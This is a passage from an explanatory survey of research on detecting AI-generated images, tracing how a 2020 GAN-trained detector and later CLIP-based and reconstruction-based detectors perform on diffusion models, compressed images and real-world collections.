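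They also sorted each generator's fakes by score to check whether the detector was reacting to visible mistakes. For most generators, the score had little connection to how good the image looked. The exceptions were BigGAN and StarGAN, where images with higher scores tended to look slightly worse.

The released detector relies heavily on color. In *Discovering Transferable Forensic Features for CNN-generated Images Detection*, Chandrasegaran, Tran and colleagues (2022) examined its roughly 27,000 feature maps, each of which records where one learned filter responds in an image. They ranked the maps by how much they contributed to a "fake" verdict and switched off the top 114. AP on StyleGAN2 fell to 55.3%, while switching off 114 maps at random left it at 98.6%. Many of the important maps responded to particular colors. When they converted fakes to grayscale, the detector's median score for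 those images dropped by more than 89% for every GAN it had not been trained on.

They suggest that GANs fail to reproduce the full range of colors in real photos, especially the rare ones. The grayscale test is weaker evidence than it seems, because a drop in the fakes' scores doesn't show that the detector can no longer rank them above photos, whose scores may drop too. The detector was also trained on color images, so grayscale images were unlike its training data. When Chandrasegaran and colleagues retrained it with half of the images in grayscale, its scores held up after the color was removed. The released detector relies heavily on color, but a detector can be trained to work without it.

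### Why "for now"

Wang and colleagues gave several reasons for the last two words of their title, beginning with how GANs train. For a given generator, the best possible discriminator outputs

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{real}(x)}{p_{real}(x) + p_{gen}(x)}$$

where $p_{real}(x)$ and $p_{gen}(x)$ are the probabilities of image x among real photos and among the generator's images. If the generator wins, the two are equal, D* is 1/2 for every image, and no detector of any kind can beat chance. In practice GAN training never gets that far, so some difference always remains to be found. Wang and colleagues warned that a better training method could change this suddenly. Their own detector could fail much sooner, since a new generator only needs flaws that differ from ProGAN's.

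A forger can also get past an imperfect detector by trying repeatedly. Detection rates describe large batches of fakes, but a forger usually needs only one picture and can choose whichever one passes. If a detector catches 95% of fakes and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of 20 passes is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64$$

or 64%. With a detector that catches 99%, it is still 18%. The forger can check the pictures at home, because the code and the trained networks are public. Nor does choosing this way cost much in realism, given how little the scores have to do with visual quality.

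A forger's attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, which somewhat lowers the chance that at least one gets past the detector. Suppose half of forgers use a generator whose images the detector always catches, and the other half use one whose images it catches 90% of the time. The detector still catches 95% of images on average, but a forger picked at random has a 44% chance of succeeding within 20 tries.

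Social media uploads are also difficult for these detectors, as they were for the warp detector. Augmentation enabled the 2020 detector to handle moderate processing, but Wang and colleagues called for much more testing under real conditions. Gragnaniello and colleagues later found that halving an image's width and height had "catastrophic effects" on the detectors they compared.

Finally, a forger may not use a generator at all. When Wang and colleagues ran the new detector on the warped faces from their 2019 project, it performed at chance. Those faces were camera photos warped in Photoshop, which leaves quite different traces from a network that generates every pixel.

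## How the 2020 detector fared against diffusion models

The diffusion models DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion, both released in 2022, could turn a written description into a realistic picture. That November, *On the Detection of Synthetic Images Generated by Diffusion Models* (Corvi, Cozzolino and colleagues, 2022) reported a broad test of GAN-trained detectors on images from such models. Several of the researchers belonged to the Naples group that had questioned the word "easy".

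They tested four detectors, all trained only on ProGAN, on 1,000 fakes from each of 12 generators and 5,000 real photos. The table gives the 2020 detector's results on seven of the generators. AUC, like AP, measures how well the scores rank fakes above real photos, and an AUC of 50% is chance.

| Generator | Accuracy | AUC | Accuracy, resized and compressed | AUC, resized and compressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
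| ProGAN (training) | 99.9% | 100% | 99.7% | 100% |
| StyleGAN2 | 74.0% | 97.3% | 54.8% | 85.0% |
| GLIDE (diffusion) | 51.1% | 62.6% | 50.3% | 65.9% |
| Latent Diffusion | 51.0% | 62.5% | 50.7% | 69.1% |
| Stable Diffusion | 50.9% | 65.9% | 50.7% | 72.9% |
| ADM (diffusion) | 50.6% | 56.3% | 50.3% | 68.1% |
| DALL-E 2 (diffusion) | 50.3% | 85.8% | 50.0% | 44.8% |

Accuracy on the diffusion models never exceeded 51.1%, which suggests that the detector labelled almost everything as real. It at least ranked StyleGAN2 fakes above real images well, but it did so poorly for Stable Diffusion.

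The original detector did poorly partly because of its network. Corvi and colleagues also tested the Naples group's modified ResNet-50, which skips the early downsampling and was trained on the same ProGAN images with heavier augmentation. Its AUC was 92.9% on Stable Diffusion and 94.9% on DALL-E 2. The ProGAN images therefore contained cues that were also useful for detecting images from these two diffusion models, and the original detector had missed most of them. On ADM, an earlier model from OpenAI, the modified network did little better than the original, with an AUC of 57.4%.

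### Fingerprints in diffusion images

Corvi and colleagues wanted to find out why some generators were harder to detect than others, so they looked for fingerprints with the method Marra and colleagues had used on GANs. They averaged the noise residuals of 1,000 images from each generator, then took the Fourier transform of each average, in which a regular pattern appears as bright peaks.

All the GANs had strong peaks, and so did GLIDE, Latent Diffusion and Stable Diffusion. The peaks for ADM and DALL-E 2 were much weaker.

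A strong fingerprint doesn't help a detector that has never learned to recognize it. When Corvi and colleagues retrained the modified network on 200,000 images from Latent Diffusion, its accuracy was 97.1% on that model and 99.7% on Stable Diffusion, which grew out of it and leaves a similar fingerprint. On DALL-E 2 and ADM, accuracy was only 50.4% and 52.9%. (One passage in the paper names ADM as the training source, but the description of the experiment and the results table both give Latent Diffusion.)

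### The JPEG shortcut

Corvi and colleagues warned that tests on uncompressed fakes can overstate a detector's accuracy. Cameras normally save photos as JPEGs, which leaves compression traces in the pixels. The fakes in the first half of their test were PNG files, a lossless format that leaves no such traces. A detector could therefore tell photos from fakes by JPEG traces alone, and it would fail once a social network compressed the fakes too.

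For the second half of the test, they cropped every image at random, resized it to 200 by 200 pixels and saved it as a JPEG. The 2020 detector's AUC on DALL-E 2 fell from 85.8% to 44.8%, slightly worse than chance. This drop would be expected if the detector had been identifying DALL-E 2's images by their lack of compression. But resizing can also erase genuine traces, so the test doesn't establish the cause. Neither explanation accounts for the rise in AUC on the other four diffusion models.

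### Wrong cut-off or missing trace

Calibration can correct only a badly placed cut-off, so it helps show whether a detector with 50% accuracy has learned any useful trace of the generator.

Yang and colleagues calibrated the 2020 detector on 16 sets of fakes, half from GANs and half from diffusion models, using 100 labelled test images to choose the new cut-off. Mean accuracy rose from 70.8% to 78.2%. On StyleGAN2 it rose from 86.9% to 96.2%, so the old cut-off had caused most of the errors there. On Stable Diffusion 1.4 it rose from 50.6% to 64.6%, but the detector still misclassified more than a third of the images. On DALL-E 2 accuracy barely changed, from 51.3% to 51.7%. Calibration should have helped far more with an AUC of 85.8%, so the DALL-E 2 result fits Corvi and colleagues' compressed images better than their uncompressed ones.

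Compression can also shift the detector's scores while largely preserving how they rank the images. When Yang and colleagues saved the test images as JPEGs at quality 90, a light compression, the 2020 detector's mean accuracy fell to 63.2%. Calibration raised it to 77.4%, almost as high as on the unaltered images.

Ebrahimi, Jamali and colleagues (2026) tested the 2020 detector with *DetectZoo*, their toolkit for running many detectors under the same conditions. The detector had an accuracy of 76.5% and an AP of 93.3% on eight of the original ForenSynths test sets, but only 52.3% and 67.3% on GenImage, a collection of images from seven diffusion models and BigGAN. The lower AP means that the detector was also worse at ranking fake images above real ones. Ebrahimi and colleagues say that they mostly used detectors trained on four ProGAN categories, so their version may be weaker than the original,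 which was trained on 20.

### Retraining on diffusion images

Yang and colleagues tested the obvious remedy, which is to keep the 2020 design and train it on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 instead.

| Generator | Accuracy | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 (training) | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Wukong | 99.3% | 99.7% |
| Midjourney | 55.1% | 76.1% |
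| GLIDE | 50.5% | 65.0% |
| VQ-Diffusion | 50.2% | 51.2% |
| ADM | 50.1% | 54.4% |
| BigGAN | 50.0% | 49.1% |

The training images covered 1,000 object categories, so a lack of variety in the subjects can't explain these failures. The ProGAN version had generalized better to other GANs than this one did to other diffusion models. Frank and Holz had found something similar when they replaced ProGAN with StyleGAN2, so the choice of training generator matters a lot.

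Calibration without labels can even lower accuracy here. Yang and colleagues' unlabelled method assumes that the scores form two clusters, one for photos and one for fakes, and looks for the boundary between them. This worked well for the ProGAN version, with a mean of 77.9%. With the retrained version, it lowered accuracy on BigGAN from 50.0% to 38.1%, presumably because the scores did not form two such clusters.

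An earlier experiment gave a more hopeful result. Wang, Bao and colleagues (2023), a different group from Efros's co-authors, found in *DIRE for Diffusion-Generated Image Detection* that the released 2020 detector averaged 51.1% accuracy on eight diffusion models. After they retrained it on images from ADM, it averaged 86.5%, including 77.4% on the first version of Stable Diffusion. But all the images showed bedrooms, a much narrower test than GenImage. The retrained detector also did far worse on JPEG-compressed images, so it may have learned the JPEG shortcut.

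Showing the network less of each picture may help it generalize. In *Look Closer*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a ResNet-50 on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Its average accuracy across GenImage was 75.1% when trained on whole images and 95.4% when trained to classify patches of 64 by 64 pixels separately. Accuracy on Midjourney rose from 61.3% to 95.6%. A small patch shows little of the scene, so the network has mostly local texture to work with. Zhang and colleagues warn that they chose the 95.4% version by its results on the test images, so the true gain is probably smaller.

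### Features from a general vision model

Ojha, Li and Lee (2023) suspected that training a network to separate photos from fakes was part of the problem, because the network may learn only one generator's flaws. Their detector, UnivFD, instead uses CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. CLIP converts each image into a list of numbers describing it. UnivFD leaves CLIP unchanged and trains only a linear classifier on those numbers, using ProGAN's images.

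A later detector, RINE, also takes features from CLIP's intermediate layers, which retain more low-level detail. Yang and colleagues tested all three ProGAN-trained detectors on the same images. Each cell gives accuracy before and after calibration.

| Generator | 2020 detector | UnivFD | RINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 86.9% → 96.2% | 75.0% → 92.6% | 94.5% → 99.3% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 50.5% → 65.0% | 63.5% → 79.2% | 83.4% → 94.0% |
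| Midjourney | 51.4% → 67.5% | 56.1% → 68.7% | 57.1% → 80.5% |
| DALL-E 2 | 51.3% → 51.7% | 50.8% → 63.0% | 54.9% → 81.5% |
| Mean of 16 | 70.8% → 78.2% | 78.4% → 86.4% | 86.8% → 94.6% |

Before calibration, all three detectors look almost equally useless on DALL-E 2 images. Calibration raises RINE's accuracy to 81.5%, so RINE already ranked those images fairly well and mainly had a badly placed cut-off. The 2020 detector didn't rank them well enough for calibration to produce a comparable gain.

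UnivFD depends on its training images too, so using a general description of an image evidently doesn't make a detector work on every generator. Qi, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *A Difference-in-Difference Approach to Detecting AI-Generated Images*, retrained it on three sets of diffusion images and found that the resulting versions averaged 69% to 79% accuracy on a range of diffusion models. The two versions trained on newer text-to-image models scored only about 51% on GAN images.

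### Reconstructing the image

Wang, Bao and colleagues took a different approach with their own detector, DIRE. It converts an image x into noise with a diffusion model, uses the same model to turn the noise back into an image x′, and computes the difference

$$\Delta(x) = |x - x'|$$

A diffusion model should reproduce a generated image more closely than a photo, which may contain details that the model can't make. A ResNet-50 trained on the differences between images and the model's reproductions of them averaged 99.9% on the bedroom pictures.

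The method should become less reliable as generators improve, because they will then reproduce photos well too. Qi and colleagues therefore reconstruct the image a second time, to get x″, and also use

$$\Delta^2(x) = |x - x'| - |x' - x''|$$

The aim is to cancel the random error that each reconstruction introduces. When the training fakes came from Kandinsky 3, a text-to-image model, this raised average accuracy on a dozen sets of diffusion images from 93.0% to 94.6%, but it requires an extra reconstruction for every image.

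### Thousands of generators

Andrew Owens, who co-wrote both Efros papers, later worked with Park on *Community Forensics* (2024), which drew its generated training images from thousands of generators, where the 2020 paper had used one. The dataset pairs 2.7 million generated images with 2.7 million real ones, about seven times as many images in total as the 2020 detector had. Their network also starts from CLIP, but unlike UnivFD it adjusts all of CLIP's weights during training. The 2020 paper had found that varying the subjects of the training pictures helps, and *Community Forensics* extends that finding to the variety of generators.

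A small, varied training set can also work well. *SSAFE* (2026) describes a detector that, like UnivFD, leaves a general vision model unchanged. The researchers tested it on recent smartphone and web photos and on images from 28 recent generators. Trained on only 10,000 images from eight generation methods, it classified 98.3% of the real photos correctly and caught 94.2% of the fakes from GPT-Image-1, an OpenAI model released in 2025. When trained on 288,000 images from two methods, it caught only 72.7% of the GPT-Image-1 fakes.

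Training on more generators did not always help, though. A detector trained on a third set, with 35 methods, scored 100% on GPT-Image-1 but only 70.4% on the much older Stable Diffusion 1.4.

### Current images

Good results on photo-like benchmarks may not carry over to other kinds of picture. Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SciFigDetect*, tested detectors on scientific figures, with fakes from two recent commercial models, Google's Nano Banana Pro and OpenAI's GPT-image-1.5. The 2020 detector caught 2.7% of the fakes. Its AP was 72.2%, but a random ranking would score about 67% because about two-thirds of the images are fake.

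Newer detectors did little better. Of the nine tested, AIDE caught the most fakes, at 15.3%, while UnivFD caught 7.8%. The test was hard because Hu and colleagues resized the fakes to match the originals and simplified the colors in diagrams. They did this to remove clues unrelated to how the figures were made, but it may also have removed real traces of generation.

Retraining the 2020 design helped it detect fakes from the generators it had seen. It detected 78.8% of the OpenAI fakes and 73.9% of the Google fakes when trained on both, but 11.1% of the Google fakes when trained only on OpenAI's.

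The 2020 design also lost little accuracy under compression. A 2025 detector called Effort was more accurate on clean images, averaging 95.6% to the 2020 design's 82.5%. After JPEG compression at quality 95, which is barely visible, Effort fell to 71.6%, while the 2020 design scored 80.8%.

Detectors do even worse on pictures in circulation. Ebrahimi and colleagues ran 15 detectors on Chameleon, a collection of especially realistic AI images and real photos. The best, DRCT, had an accuracy of 64.0% and an AP of 60.3%. UnivFD was 54.8% accurate, down from 78.9% on GenImage.

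*The Synthetic Media Shift* (2026) points out that most studies have relied on curated collections of fakes instead of images that people actually shared. *WildAIGC-Bench* (2026) addresses this with 600 generated or edited images that had circulated as evidence about public events, found through news outlets, fact-checkers and social media. It also includes 638 genuine photos of related subjects.

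All ten specialized image detectors tested did worse on this collection than they did on average across eight other benchmarks. For 37% of the AI images, at least three-quarters of the detectors tested labeled the image real. Cropping a social media post to just the picture helped most of the specialized detectors catch more fakes. Most of them still missed small local edits, even when they correctly labeled the original photo real.

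Some generators add a watermark, a hidden signal, to their pictures. Checking for it avoids the search for accidental traces, but in October 2026 the British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported apparent false alarms from such checks. Newer images are also harder for people to detect. The research group Epoch AI found that people's accuracy was 71% on early Midjourney images but only 54%, little better than chance, on images from models released since 2025.
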